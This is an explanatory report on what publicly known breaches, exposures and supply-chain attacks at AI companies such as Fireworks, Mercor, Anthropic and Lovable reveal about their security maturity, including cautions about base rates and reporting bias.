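# What breaches at AI companies show about their security

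## What security maturity means and which firms are being judged

Companies that build or sell artificial intelligence have grown faster than almost any firms before them, and since 2023 leaks, intrusions and cases of exposed data at these companies have become public. A group of firms' breach record consists of the publicly known security incidents at those firms, however they came to light. The AI companies' record is useful to customers, investors and governments because these companies hold business secrets, private conversations and some of the most expensive software ever made, and outsiders have few other ways to judge how well they guard them.

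Outsiders want to know the firms' security maturity, which is how far a firm assigns its protections to particular people, staffs them, tests them and repeats them as routine, rather than improvising when something goes wrong. This differs from having had no incidents, since a mature firm can still suffer a break-in, and a startup with hardly any protections may have a clean record because no attacker has heard of it.

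### How maturity scales work

Most maturity scales describe roughly the same progression, from ad hoc to defined, then measured, then improved. One example is how a firm closes the accounts of people who leave. In an ad hoc firm, this happens only if someone remembers. Once the firm has defined the process, a written procedure names who closes the accounts and by when. A firm that measures the process knows how many hours pass between a departure and the last closed account, and a firm that improves it uses those numbers to find out, for example, why contractors' accounts stay open longest.

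The Cybersecurity Framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a widely used security guide for organisations of any size. Version 2.0 (NIST, 2024) divides the work into six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Its four Tiers, called Partial, Risk Informed, Repeatable and Adaptive, describe how rigorously an organisation governs and manages its risks. At Tier 1, risk strategy is "ad hoc at best", according to a Packt textbook. At Tier 2, managers have approved security practices, but these may not apply across the whole organisation. At Tier 3, the practices are formal policy, and at Tier 4, the organisation keeps revising them based on experience.

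Drata, which sells compliance software, points out that the Tiers do not measure the maturity of processes over time, unlike older models such as CMMI, a scale that began in software engineering. NIST also sets no single standard for everybody. An organisation writes one profile of the outcomes it achieves now and another of those it is aiming for, and the right target depends on its mission and the threats it faces. A routine that suits a small design agency could be reckless at a company holding the passwords of ten thousand others. NIST notes that organisations generally do not share their profiles publicly.

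Half of NIST's functions (detecting, responding and recovering) assume that protection will sometimes fail, so a single incident can count both for and against a firm. Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, discovered an intruder on October 6, 2026. *Fireworks AI Wants $40 Billion. Its Last Revenue Number Is From July* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) relays the company's account that containment began the day staff identified the activity. Eighteen days after the discovery, attackers reached Fireworks' development machines through an outside cloud provider, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). If the company's account is right, the prompt containment suggests that the firm responds well to incidents. The second intrusion raises doubts about how well its security covered its suppliers. It would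 be more informative to know how long the first intruder had been inside before anyone noticed, which a same-day response does not show.

### Breaches, exposures and reported flaws

The word "breach" is more useful if it covers only incidents in which an unauthorised party got into systems or took data, as happened in both Fireworks incidents. Press coverage tends to use it for every security failure.

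An exposure is data or access left open to outsiders, whether or not anyone is known to have used it. A reported flaw is a weakness that a researcher finds and discloses to the firm before anyone has misused it. Suppose a researcher notices that changing one digit in a web address brings up another customer's invoice. She tests this on two accounts of her own and writes to the company, which fixes the defect the same week, before anyone is harmed.

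The category of a case can change as more evidence emerges. An open database found by a researcher is an exposure, but if access logs show that someone had already stolen the data, it was a breach. If the firm kept no logs, it may never be able to tell which it was.

Lumping the categories together hides what went wrong. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents that uses software to write summaries and assign labels. One entry, *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships*, covers both an attack on the training-data supplier Mercor and a leak of source code from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The monitor labels both events as AI incidents, although the entry describes the Anthropic leak as "not a hack". That may be reasonable for counting harms, but the two events have little in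 common as evidence about security maturity. Criminals had tampered with a tool that Mercor relied on, whereas Anthropic's code leaked without an attacker.

### Three kinds of firm and what each holds

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their distinctive asset is model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever copies the weights has the model, without the cost of training it and without the developer's rules on its use. (The research organisation RAND grades the protection of weights from SL1 to SL5, by the strength of the attacker each level should stop.)

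Anthropic's prospectus, the document it published before selling shares to the public, gives some idea of the demand. The company disclosed that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were breaking its terms or policies (Fried, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*). Revenue was $16.3 billion in the first six months alone, so even 5% of the nine-month total is more than $800 million. Some outside experts think much of this was distillation, in which someone queries a model a huge number of times and trains another model on the answers. Distillation is not a breach, and it yields only an imitation of the model. But if the experts are right, people are paying very large sums for imitations, and a copy of the weights would be worth more.

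AI infrastructure startups supply AI developers with hosting, software tools or training data. Two examples are Fireworks, which was founded in 2022 and has more than 10,000 customers, and Fal, which runs image, video and audio models for developers. Such firms attract thieves largely because they hold other people's property, above all secrets, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that give a person or program access to a system. The first intruder at Fireworks got into the environment variables of some customers' jobs. These are settings that a program reads as it runs, and developers often keep secrets there.

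Access to computing is also worth stealing because thieves can quickly turn it into money. Criminals hijack a company's access to large language models, then use or resell it while the company pays. Google's threat analysts and its incident-response arm, Mandiant, call this LLMjacking. Greig quotes their finding that fraudulent charges in individual incidents exceeded $100,000 in a day and reached $1 million at some organisations before anyone cut off the access.

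Suppliers of training data hold information about what the labs are working on. Mercor recruits experts in medicine, law and other fields to help improve AI models, and its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Mercor was attacked in 2026, and the thieves may have obtained customers' datasets and details of their secret projects, according to unconfirmed reports described in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026).

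Application startups build products on models that others have trained. They usually have no frontier weights to lose, but they hold their users' conversations and personal data, which may include medical worries, draft contracts or a customer's entire source code, depending on the product. Many also hold keys to paid accounts with model providers, which makes them targets for LLMjacking.

The three kinds of firm overlap and depend on one another. OpenAI trains models and runs ChatGPT, so it guards both weights and conversations. Notion, which makes workplace software, was using Fireworks to classify customers' AI activity and to run some of the models in its product. Notion's customers may never have heard of Fireworks, but on November 6, 2026, Fireworks told Notion that the attackers might have accessed customer data.

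### How fast the firms have grown

Anthropic is the best-documented case because of its share sale. Pasricha, in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, counted 85 Anthropic employees at the start of the year (evidently 2023) and 300 later that year, while OpenAI grew from 375 to 770. Fortune (2025) puts Anthropic's figure for late 2023 nearer 500, so the early numbers are rough. Anthropic later reported in its own filing that it had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on September 30, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026).

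Anthropic's revenue has grown much faster than its workforce. It rose from $41 million in 2023 to $4.6 billion in 2025 (Lorica 2026, *Anthropic's IPO*), and revenue in the first half of 2026 was about fourteen times that of the first half of 2025. Each employee now accounts for over $6.6 million of revenue a year, up from $1.4 million a year earlier.

Investors have supplied money to match. OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment in February 2026 (OpenAI, *Scaling AI for everyone*, 2026) and has reportedly raised a further $11 billion since (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026). Anthropic raised $30 billion the same month (Axios, *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation*, 2026), then a record $81.3 billion when it went public in November (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Infrastructure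 startups have raised less, but their valuations have climbed just as steeply. Fal raised $1.3 billion in its latest round (Rojas, *Fal raises $1.3 billion as AI inference startup doubles valuation to $16B*, 2026), and Fireworks raised $1.51 billion in July (Reuters, *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks valued at $17.5 billion in latest funding*, 2026).

| Firm | Earlier valuation | Later valuation | Source |
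|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $730 billion before new money, February 2026 | $1.25 trillion (reported), November 2026 | OpenAI; Deutscher |
| Anthropic | $380 billion, February 2026 | Above $2 trillion for part of November 19, 2026 | Axios; CBS News |
| Fal | $8 billion, seven months before the later figure | $16 billion, November 2026 | Rojas |
| Fireworks | $17.5 billion, July 2026 | $30–40 billion (reported asking price), October 2026 | Reuters; Nexithon Technologies |
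| Modal, another hosting startup | $4.65 billion | $15.75 billion, five months later | Nexithon Technologies |

Figures for application startups are less well supported. *Anthropic hits $965B valuation in 5 years, $9.4M revenue per employee*, an unsigned web page from ontargetish, reports that four years after its founding, the coding tool Cursor had annualised revenue of $2 billion, a staff in the low hundreds and a $60 billion deal with SpaceX. The page does not give enough support for these figures.

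The worry is that security does not keep up with a firm's growth. Nexithon Technologies, a minor commentary site, makes this complaint bluntly about Fireworks, which was seeking to double its valuation while its security team was still containing a breach. The complaint is plausible because what a firm holds becomes more valuable as soon as a big customer signs, and each new employee, supplier and product adds accounts and systems that someone has to watch. Security routines take longer to develop, since a company has to hire people who know the work, let them learn systems that keep changing, and give them enough authority to slow a launch.

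Growth figures alone cannot establish that this has happened, because a valuation can double without the firm adding any servers. Fast growth also pays for defences, and Anthropic, with more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, can afford them. High revenue per employee can help or hurt security. A smaller staff gives an attacker fewer people to trick, but it also leaves fewer people to notice that something is wrong, particularly where software agents do work that people used to do. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reports that Anthropic warned prospective investors that autonomous AI systems could bring security failures and liabilities that insurance may not cover, and that human reviewers may be unable to keep pace.

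### Where the record comes from

Much of what the public knows about a breach starts with a notice from the affected company, which may change as the investigation goes on. Fireworks' October bulletin described access to a limited number of customers' jobs. By November 9 the company was also reporting stolen billing information and a second intrusion. Notices from customers can fill gaps. Notion's, for example, gave the dates when Fireworks had alerted it.

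Every US state requires companies to tell residents when an unauthorized person obtains certain kinds of personal data about them, and several state attorneys general, including those of California and Maine, post the notices online. The theft of source code or model weights does not necessarily require such a notice. Security researchers publish exposures and flaws they find, and journalists press companies to confirm information that is already circulating.

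Criminals are a source too, but they gain by exaggerating. In the Mercor case, the company confirmed to Nolan that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the tampering with LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services. The extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code, and published samples that appeared to include internal Slack data. Mercor did not answer specific questions about those claims. So the intrusion is established, but the figure for the size of the theft comes only from the gang.

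Incident databases such as the OECD's gather all this into searchable entries, but most entries rest on press reports, so an entry is rarely independent evidence that something happened. Each of these channels also favours some incidents over others, which limits what anyone can infer from the number of recorded incidents.

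## What a list of breaches can and cannot show

AI companies repeatedly appear on lists of breaches, but this is weak evidence that they are careless. For these companies, the lists don't give a rate of incidents per firm per year, and the chance that an incident is listed differs between careful and careless firms.

### The missing denominator

An analyst turns a count of incidents into a rate by dividing it by the number of firms that could have had an incident and by how long each was at risk. The usual unit is the firm-year, so a startup observed from January 2023 through December 2025 contributes three. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 AI firms had 10 known incidents in 2023 and 500 AI firms had 30 in 2026. The count would have tripled, but the rate would have fallen from 10 to 6 per hundred firm-years.

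Dividing incidents by the number of firms can also reverse a ranking. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) draws on a commercial database of more than 150,000 incidents across all industries. Firms with less than $100 million in annual revenue had the largest share of incidents, but the order reversed when the researchers allowed for the number of firms of each size. Firms with revenue above $100 billion scored 620 on the study's relative scale, and those below $10 million scored 0.53.

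There is no agreed count of AI firms from which to calculate a breach rate. Frontier labs are few enough to list by name, but application startups are hard to separate from ordinary software companies, many of which have added an AI feature to an older product. If an accounting program with a new chatbot leaks invoices, a journalist may well call it an AI breach, yet few people would count every maker of accounting software as an AI firm.

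Cyentia has the same difficulty with the economy as a whole. It does not know how many organisations exist, so it estimates the yearly probability of an incident from the organisations already in its incident database. This leaves out firms with no known incident, which pushes the estimates up. It estimates that a typical firm in 2024 had a 9.3% chance of at least one incident in the following year, and that a firm in the information sector, which includes software publishers, had an 8.4% chance. The study has no category for AI developers.

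The number of incidents is no more reliable. According to the OECD entry on the LiteLLM attack, thousands of firms were affected, so a database could record one incident or thousands. Counts also depend on how a breach is defined. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which pools cases from almost a hundred contributors, calls an incident a breach only if someone has confirmed that data reached an unauthorised party. It lists about three times as many incidents in finance (3,809) as in education (1,302), but nearly the same number of confirmed breaches (1,300 and 1,252).

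### How incidents go missing

*Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025) explains that an incident enters a database only after someone detects it, someone reports it, and the compilers record it. Some incidents go missing from the data at each step, and more go missing for some firms than for others.

Small firms are worse at detecting attacks. In a survey by the security company Sophos (2026), organisations with 100 to 250 employees were nearly twice as likely as those with more than 1,000 to miss an attack on their user accounts and credentials. Many AI startups are that size or smaller, so their clean records may be partly due to attacks going unnoticed.

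Slow detection and reporting also make incidents seem less frequent in recent months than they were. In Cyentia's main dataset, incidents appeared to fall sharply in the last quarter of 2024. The researchers then checked a service that tracks news of cyberattacks as it appears, found more than 3,500 incidents in that quarter, and concluded the fall was not real. Any list of AI breaches compiled at the end of 2026 will omit some of that year's incidents for the same reason.

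*On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations* (Ali and Hicks, 2026) cites an estimate that only about 3% of incidents become public, and reports that a firm's revenue, its industry and the type of incident affect which ones do. Even a legal duty to report reveals only some incidents. The NIS Regulations require operators of essential services, such as hospitals and water companies, to report incidents that seriously disrupt those services. Ali and Hicks found through freedom-of-information requests that regulators received 30 reports of cybersecurity incidents in 2024. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre counted 89 significant or highly significant incidents in its own 2024 reporting year.

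The two figures cover different twelve-month periods, and the centre also helps organisations outside essential services, so the gap between the figures does not measure evasion. Part of the problem may be the legal test for these operators, which is whether a service was disrupted. Copying data while leaving everything running might not meet that test. The same might be true of copying model weights, since the original would stay in place and keep working.

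New laws can change the number of recorded breaches even if the underlying risk stays the same. *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment* cites a finding that recorded breaches in the United States grew substantially after states began to require notification. *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* (2023) makes the broader point that totals may rise because of better data collection even if the level of risk is constant. Verizon also warns readers that reporting rules and outside scrutiny can affect how an industry appears to compare with others.

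The press favours large and dramatic cases. Among the 2024 incidents with known losses, the median loss was $28.5 million in the news-tracking data that Cyentia used and $950,000 in its main dataset. Among the ways attackers got in, supply-chain compromise, where they reach a firm through software or a supplier it trusts, ranked third in the news data and ninth in the main dataset. Cyentia suspects that journalists are keener to find such details than companies are to disclose them. News reports may therefore overstate how common these attacks are, and official notices may understate it.

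Famous firms attract more reporters and more security researchers, who can gain more recognition for finding a flaw at OpenAI than for finding the same flaw at a small startup. Tech.co's *OpenAI Has Been Breached More Than 1000 Times* reports that Cybernews, a security news site, counted 1,140 breaches at the company. Cybernews found recorded breaches for only five of the ten leading language models it studied. The OpenAI count is implausibly high for separate intrusions into the company's own systems. It probably includes lesser events, such as leaked login details, which become more common as a company gains staff and users.

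A firm that keeps good logs, looks for intruders and publishes what it finds will also have more breaches on its record. Fireworks now has two intrusions on its record partly because it disclosed them, while a rival that suffered the same attacks and kept quiet would have none.

### How much one incident should change an opinion

An incident counts against a firm to the extent that such incidents become known more often at firms with immature security than at firms with mature security. Statisticians express this comparison as a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds of the claim before seeing the evidence by this ratio gives the odds after seeing it.

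The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the odds that a firm is immature are even (1 to 1), and that 60% of immature firms and 30% of mature firms have a known incident in a given year. The likelihood ratio is 60/30, or 2, so one known incident raises the odds to 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. Counting firms gives the same result. Among 200 firms, half of them immature, 60 immature firms and 30 mature firms have a known incident, so 60 of the 90 firms with incidents, or 67%, are immature.

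Now suppose the firms are famous, and researchers and reporters examine them so closely that 60% of the mature ones have a known incident too. The ratio is then 1, so the probability stays at 50%. The observer learns nothing about the firm's maturity from the incident, however serious it was for the people whose data leaked.

If mature firms detect and disclose a larger share of their incidents, a known incident can even suggest that a firm is mature. Suppose that 80% of immature firms suffer an incident in a year, and that they notice it half the time and disclose half of what they notice. The public then learns of an incident at 20% of them (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5). Suppose that only 30% of mature firms suffer one, but that they notice 90% of incidents and disclose 80% of those. The public then learns of an incident at 21.6% of them (0.3 × 0.9 × 0.8). If a firm was equally likely to be mature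 or immature, news of an incident would slightly lower the probability that it is immature, from 50% to 48%, even though mature firms are much safer.

A year with no known incident is also evidence, though usually weaker than an incident. With the original figures, 40% of immature firms and 70% of mature ones have no known incident in a year, so such a year lowers the probability that a firm is immature from 50% to 36%. No theft of a frontier lab's weights is publicly known, but this is reassuring only to the extent that such a theft would probably have come to light.

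The starting estimate also matters. Someone who begins by thinking that only one firm in five is immature would put the probability at 33% after an incident with a ratio of 2. Two people who start from different estimates can therefore read the same news story correctly and still disagree about the company.

Nobody has measured these percentages for AI companies, so the calculation cannot give a real probability for any of them. It does identify the figure that most commentary on AI breaches leaves out, which is how often a well-run company under the same scrutiny would have had the same kind of incident.

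### Lists, scans and surveys

Lists of incidents are most useful for learning how particular failures happened, because a detailed case can trace an attack from the first stolen password to the loss of data. They are a poor guide to how common such failures are.

Scanning a defined group gives a better estimate of how common security problems are than a list of breaches does. A researcher chooses the firms before knowing which have problems, checks them all in the same way, and keeps those with no findings in the total. The security company Wiz did this when it searched for secrets that leading AI companies had leaked in public code, and others have done it with large numbers of AI apps.

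Cybernews scanned 52 of the most-visited AI tools in February 2025, using only information available from outside. It found that 84% had suffered at least one data breach and that 51% had had company login details stolen, according to Security Today's *Analysis of AI Tools Shows 85 Percent Have Been Breached* (2025). These figures are less damning when compared with the same index's results for other companies. Mammoth Times' *96% of S&P 500 companies had data breaches* (2025) reprints the results for large American companies, and JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, reports those for 391 of the world's largest oil and gas companies.

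| Group | Graded A | Graded D or F | Any breach on record | Breach in past 30 days | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 popular AI tools | 33% | 41% | 84% | 36% | Security Today |
| S&P 500 companies | 6% | 89% | 96% | Not given | Mammoth Times |
| 391 oil and gas companies | 10% | 69% | Not given | Over 50% | JPT |

The AI tools do better than the other companies wherever the table allows a comparison. This is poor evidence that AI companies are safer, since the other companies are mostly older and much larger, with more systems to scan and more years in which to be breached. Looking only at the past 30 days reduces the effect of age but not of size. An outside scan also misses much of what makes a firm mature, such as whether anyone reads the access logs. And if the Cybernews definition of a breach is broad enough to count 1,140 at OpenAI, a high percentage for any group is unsurprising.

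No published study appears to compare breach rates at AI firms with those at other software firms of similar age and size. Researchers could do this by listing AI startups from funding records, pairing each with another software startup of the same founding year and headcount, and searching for incidents at both with equal effort. They would still have to correct for the extra press attention that AI firms receive, perhaps by counting only incidents that companies must report by law.

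Surveys can cover incidents that never became public, because companies may tell a researcher in confidence what they would not announce. The best known is IBM's annual Cost of a Data Breach Report. For the 2026 edition, the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, studied 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026, according to IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026). More than 20% reported a breach that targeted an AI model or application. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that 92% of these organisations lacked proper AI access controls, which limit who may use an AI system and what data it can reach.

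The 92% describes organisations that use AI, in 17 industries including banking, healthcare and energy, so it can't be read as a figure for AI companies. If a hospital connects a chatbot to its patient records and lets every employee query it, the hospital is the one that failed to restrict access. The most common causes of the AI-related breaches were also ordinary. Compromised applications, plug-ins or APIs (the interfaces programs use to exchange data) accounted for 27%, and wrongly configured cloud services for another 27%.

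The 92% figure also needs to be compared with the rate among organisations that had no AI-related breach. If 92% of those also lacked the controls, the lack of controls would not explain the breaches. IBM gives part of this comparison, reporting that only 40% of the whole sample used access controls on AI models and data. If the survey question behind the 40% matches the one behind the 92%, and exactly one in five organisations had an AI-related breach, then about 120 organisations had such a breach and about 10 of them had controls. Among the other 482, about 231 had controls, so roughly 52% lacked them.

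A gap between 92% and 52% is large enough to suggest that access controls help, but it depends on about ten organisations and on two questions that may have been worded differently. Organisations may also have judged their controls more harshly after an attacker got past them. Every organisation in the comparison group had suffered some other kind of breach, so the survey cannot show how common the controls are among organisations that had no breach.

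Netwrix, which sells security software, surveyed 1,889 organisations for its *2026 Data and Identity Security Report* (2026), including some that had not been breached. Where AI had greatly increased the number of accounts and other identities needing access, 43% of organisations reported a breach in the past year, compared with 11% where AI had made little difference to access. The gap persisted among organisations that were ahead on core security practices. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, reports that the heaviest users of AI also took account and access management most seriously. Their higher breach rate is therefore hard to attribute to carelessness. They have more to protect and may also detect more breaches. Like IBM's survey, Netwrix's covers organisations that use AI, so it doesn't give a breach rate for the companies that build it.

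### Details that matter more than the count

Some incidents have a much higher likelihood ratio than others. For example, a firm might learn from a stranger that an intruder has been inside its systems for six months, and got in through a weakness that was also exploited a year earlier. If that happened to 12% of immature firms and 2% of mature ones (again, invented figures), the ratio would be 6, and even odds that the firm is immature would become a probability of 86%. The details of an incident therefore deserve more weight than the fact that it happened.

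Judging a firm's security from a breach starts with the cause, because some failures can happen to nearly any firm. An attacker who exploits a previously unknown flaw in widely used software may get past a careful firm. But a break-in through the account of an employee who left a year earlier shows that the firm does not routinely close old accounts.

IBM's 2026 survey gives a rough benchmark for detection time. Organisations took an average of 183 days to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). A firm that finds an intruder within days is doing far better than that. However, investigators need logs to determine when the intruder got in. If a company deletes its logs after 30 days, they may find no trace of earlier activity and report a shorter intrusion than the real one.

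It also matters who found the problem. If a firm's own staff found it, that is evidence that someone was watching, as Fireworks says its staff were in October 2026. It is a worse sign if the firm first hears from a customer or an extortion gang. Reports from outside researchers fall somewhere between, and can count in a firm's favour if it invited people to look for flaws and fixed what they found.

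Repeated incidents are more serious when they share a cause, because after the first one the company had a warning and a reason to pay for a fix. A large firm with thousands of systems may have several incidents in a year with no common cause. When a firm has two incidents close together, as Fireworks did, an outsider would want to know whether the second attacker used a weakness that the first incident had already revealed.

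Candour is the hardest of these to judge. A useful notice gives the dates, how the intruder got in, what they took and what investigators have yet to establish, and the company corrects it as it learns more. Fireworks' later statement was worse for the company than its first, which could mean it was being open about new findings or had known too little at the start. A company that stays silent, as Mercor did about the extortion gang's claims, may be hiding a serious loss, but its lawyers or the police may also have asked it to say nothing during an investigation.

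## The recurring causes of breaches at AI companies

Four weaknesses recur in detailed accounts of security incidents at AI companies. Firms leave secrets in public code, leave databases open, install software that attackers have tampered with, and give credentials to suppliers that later lose them. Each weakness has a well-known remedy, so readers can often tell from a detailed account which routine precaution a firm lacked.

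### Secrets in public code

A program needs secrets, such as the key that lets it query a language model, to use other services. Mature firms keep secrets in a separate encrypted store, limit what each one gives access to, and replace them on a schedule. The usual failure starts when a developer pastes a key into the code to get something working. If that code later becomes public on GitHub, a code-sharing site, anyone can copy the key. The firm then has to cancel the key, because deleting it from the code leaves it visible in earlier versions.

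The best evidence on how common this is comes from Wiz, a cloud security company. In November 2025 it published the results of a search for secrets belonging to the Forbes AI 50, a list of leading private AI companies. According to SecurityWeek's *Many Forbes AI 50 Companies Leak Secrets on GitHub*, Wiz looked in places that ordinary scans often miss, including each project's full change history, deleted copies of projects, logs of automated jobs, and the short snippets of code that developers share as "gists". Wiz also searched the personal projects of the companies' staff and contributors, and looked for keys to specialist AI services that general scanners may not recognise.

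Wiz found verified leaks at 65% of the companies with a presence on GitHub. Some reports apply the figure to all 50 companies, but 65% of 50 is not a whole number. The leaked keys and tokens were for services such as Hugging Face, where developers store and share models, and ElevenLabs, which generates speech. Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Leading AI Companies Found With Verified Secrets Leaks* reports that one token, left in a deleted copy of a project, gave access to roughly 1,000 private models.

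One company leaked secrets although it had only 14 members on GitHub and no public projects. The leak may have come from someone's personal account, which a company can easily forget to check. Wiz found no leaks at another company with 60 public projects and 28 members, and attributes this to good management of secrets. Two companies are too few to establish what works, but the second shows that a young AI company can publish a lot of code without leaking keys.

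In the 65% figure, a firm that leaked one key in its entire history counts the same as a firm that leaks keys every month, and some keys give access to nothing important. Wiz also sells products that find such leaks, and it did not run the same deep search on a matched group of other software companies. Its result therefore shows that leaks are common at leading AI firms, but not that they are more common there than elsewhere.

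The companies' responses are better evidence of their security maturity than the leaks themselves, because a developer can accidentally leak a key at almost any firm. LangChain, which makes tools for building AI applications, and ElevenLabs fixed their leaks quickly. But nearly half of Wiz's warnings either never reached the company or got no reply, and many of the companies had no official channel for such reports. If nobody at a company is responsible for reading outside warnings, a leaked key may keep working for months after a stranger finds it.

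### Databases that anyone can read

Many small apps have no server of their own. The app on a user's phone connects directly to a database hosted by a service such as Google's Firebase or Supabase. The app contains a key that identifies the database, and anyone who takes the app apart can read that key. This is safe by design, as long as the developer has written rules about who can see which data.

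Suppose a chatbot app stores every message in one table, and each row includes the writer's account number. A row-level access rule makes the database return a row only when that number matches the logged-in user's. If the developer never writes the rule, anyone with the key can read the whole table. The developer may not notice, because the app requests only the current user's messages and so seems to work. A developer can test for the fault by creating two accounts and trying to read one account's data from the other.

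Three groups of researchers have looked for exposed data in large numbers of apps, with very different results. CovertLabs, a security research group, listed 198 iPhone apps, many of them AI apps, in a public register in early 2026 and reported that 196 were exposing data. With a rate that high (99%), the apps are very unlikely to have been a random sample, so the register can't be used to estimate what share of all AI apps expose data. It is good evidence that popular apps can do so, since one of those affected, Chat & Ask AI, had millions of users.

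Cybernews examined far more apps, finding 38,630 in Google's Android store that advertised AI features. It reported that 72% had at least one secret written into their code. That figure overstates the risk, because Cybernews counted many identifiers for Google's cloud services, which do not give access to anything by themselves. It also found 285 Firebase databases that required no login. Even if each belonged to a different app, fewer than 1% of the apps would be affected. About four in ten of those databases contained a table whose name suggested that an outsider had already tested whether they could get in, so some of these exposures had probably become breaches.

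In 2025, Escape, which like Wiz sells security testing, examined about 5,600 publicly available apps, most of them built with tools that write code from a user's description. It reported more than 2,000 serious vulnerabilities, over 400 exposed secrets and 175 cases of exposed personal data, including medical records and bank details. Escape counted flaws rather than flawed apps, so the share of apps with serious vulnerabilities can't be calculated from the 2,000. The 175 cases can affect at most about 3% of the apps. Escape had no comparison group of similar apps written by hand.

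The scans suggest that a small percentage of AI apps have completely open databases, while less serious faults are much more common. Open databases still number in the hundreds across tens of thousands of apps, and a single one can hold millions of conversations.

A software change can also bring back an access fault that a firm had already fixed, which programmers call a regression. In April 2026 a researcher showed that someone with a free account on Lovable, one of the best-known tools for building apps from a description, could read other people's source code and chats with the AI in older projects. Lovable at first described the visibility of public projects as intentional. It then acknowledged that, while reorganising its permissions in February, it had accidentally restored access to chats that it had earlier closed off.

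The usual defence is an automated test, run before every release, that tries to read another user's data and blocks the release if it succeeds. Outside researchers had reported Lovable's problem through its bug bounty programme, but the people handling the reports relied on outdated guidance about what the product should do, so they thought the behaviour was deliberate and closed the reports. Lovable did have a channel for warnings, which many of the firms in Wiz's study lacked.

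### Tampered software

Modern programs consist largely of other people's code. A developer who installs one free library may also install dozens of others it depends on, and most companies never read them. Companies can reduce the risk of a supply-chain compromise by specifying the exact version of each library they use, waiting a few days before accepting a new version, and keeping important secrets away from the machines that build and test software.

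The attack on LiteLLM in March 2026 passed through several companies' tools, starting with Trivy, a free program that checks software for known weaknesses. Attackers tampered with Trivy, and LiteLLM's automated build system ran the tampered version. That system also held the token that LiteLLM's maintainers used to publish new releases on PyPI, the main public collection of Python software. The tampered version of Trivy copied the token, which let the attackers publish software under LiteLLM's name.

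On March 24 the attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. Both contained code that searched a machine for passwords, cloud keys and other secrets and sent them to the attackers. In 1.82.8, this code ran whenever Python started, even if the user never opened LiteLLM. A bug in the code made an engineer's computer run out of memory, which led him to investigate and helped expose the attack. PyPI blocked both versions within a few hours, but the attack still affected many companies because automated systems install new releases of popular libraries without anyone deciding to.

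LiteLLM, which held two security certifications at the time, could have limited the damage by pinning Trivy to a specific version and by not keeping a permanent publishing token in its build system. PyPI lets build systems request a short-lived token for each release, and these tokens are much less useful to a thief.

Mercor, the supplier of training data, confirmed that the tampering with LiteLLM had affected it. This suggests that the malicious code copied secrets from a Mercor machine and that somebody used them to enter its systems. But Mercor did not explain in its confirmation how the gang Lapsus$ got the data it advertised, and researchers attributed the LiteLLM attack to a group with a different name. Lapsus$ may have bought the stolen secrets or worked with the people who took them.

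The breach is therefore weak evidence that Mercor was careless. Its managers had little influence over how LiteLLM protected a publishing token, and the same attack reached thousands of companies. A better measure of Mercor's security maturity is how much an attacker could reach with the secrets on one machine, which was a great deal if the gang's claims are true.

Attackers can also get into other companies through the AI tools those companies use. Vercel, a platform for publishing web applications, blamed an intrusion into its internal systems on a "small, third-party AI tool", according to iTnews' *Cloud deployment firm Vercel breached, advises secrets rotation*. An employee can connect such a tool to a work account in a minute or two, and the tool may keep its access long after the employee stops using it.

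### Credentials stolen from suppliers

Companies usually have to give their suppliers some access, often a key to a storage area. A careful company limits the key to the data the supplier needs, makes it work only from the supplier's network, and sets it to expire. Without those limits, anyone who steals the key can do whatever the supplier could do, and their activity looks legitimate.

The two intrusions at Fireworks in October 2026 show how far such a theft can spread. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that the first intruder used Fireworks' own internal credentials, and that the company has not said how the intruder got them. Fireworks initially said it had no evidence of access to customers' models or datasets. By November 9 it had found that the intruder had reached datasets and parts of customers' model weights for a limited set of accounts. The second intrusion, on October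 24, involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customers' data, according to an unnamed source in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

Uber had set up a cloud storage environment for Fireworks. *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses* (Lilly, 2026) reports that on October 7, someone with valid supplier credentials read data there on 149,346 people, including images of their driver's licences. Uber's alerts never fired, according to David. The supplier told Uber about the stolen credentials on October 9, and Uber cut the connection. It took until October 13 to establish that the intruder had read personal data, according to Claims Journal's *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen in Data Breach* (2026).

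These dates weaken the case that Fireworks responded promptly. Its staff began containment on October 6, but the intruder read Uber's data a day later. Fireworks may have secured its own systems first without realising that it also held keys to other companies' systems. A supplier with a current list of every customer key it holds can have them all cancelled within hours of an intrusion.

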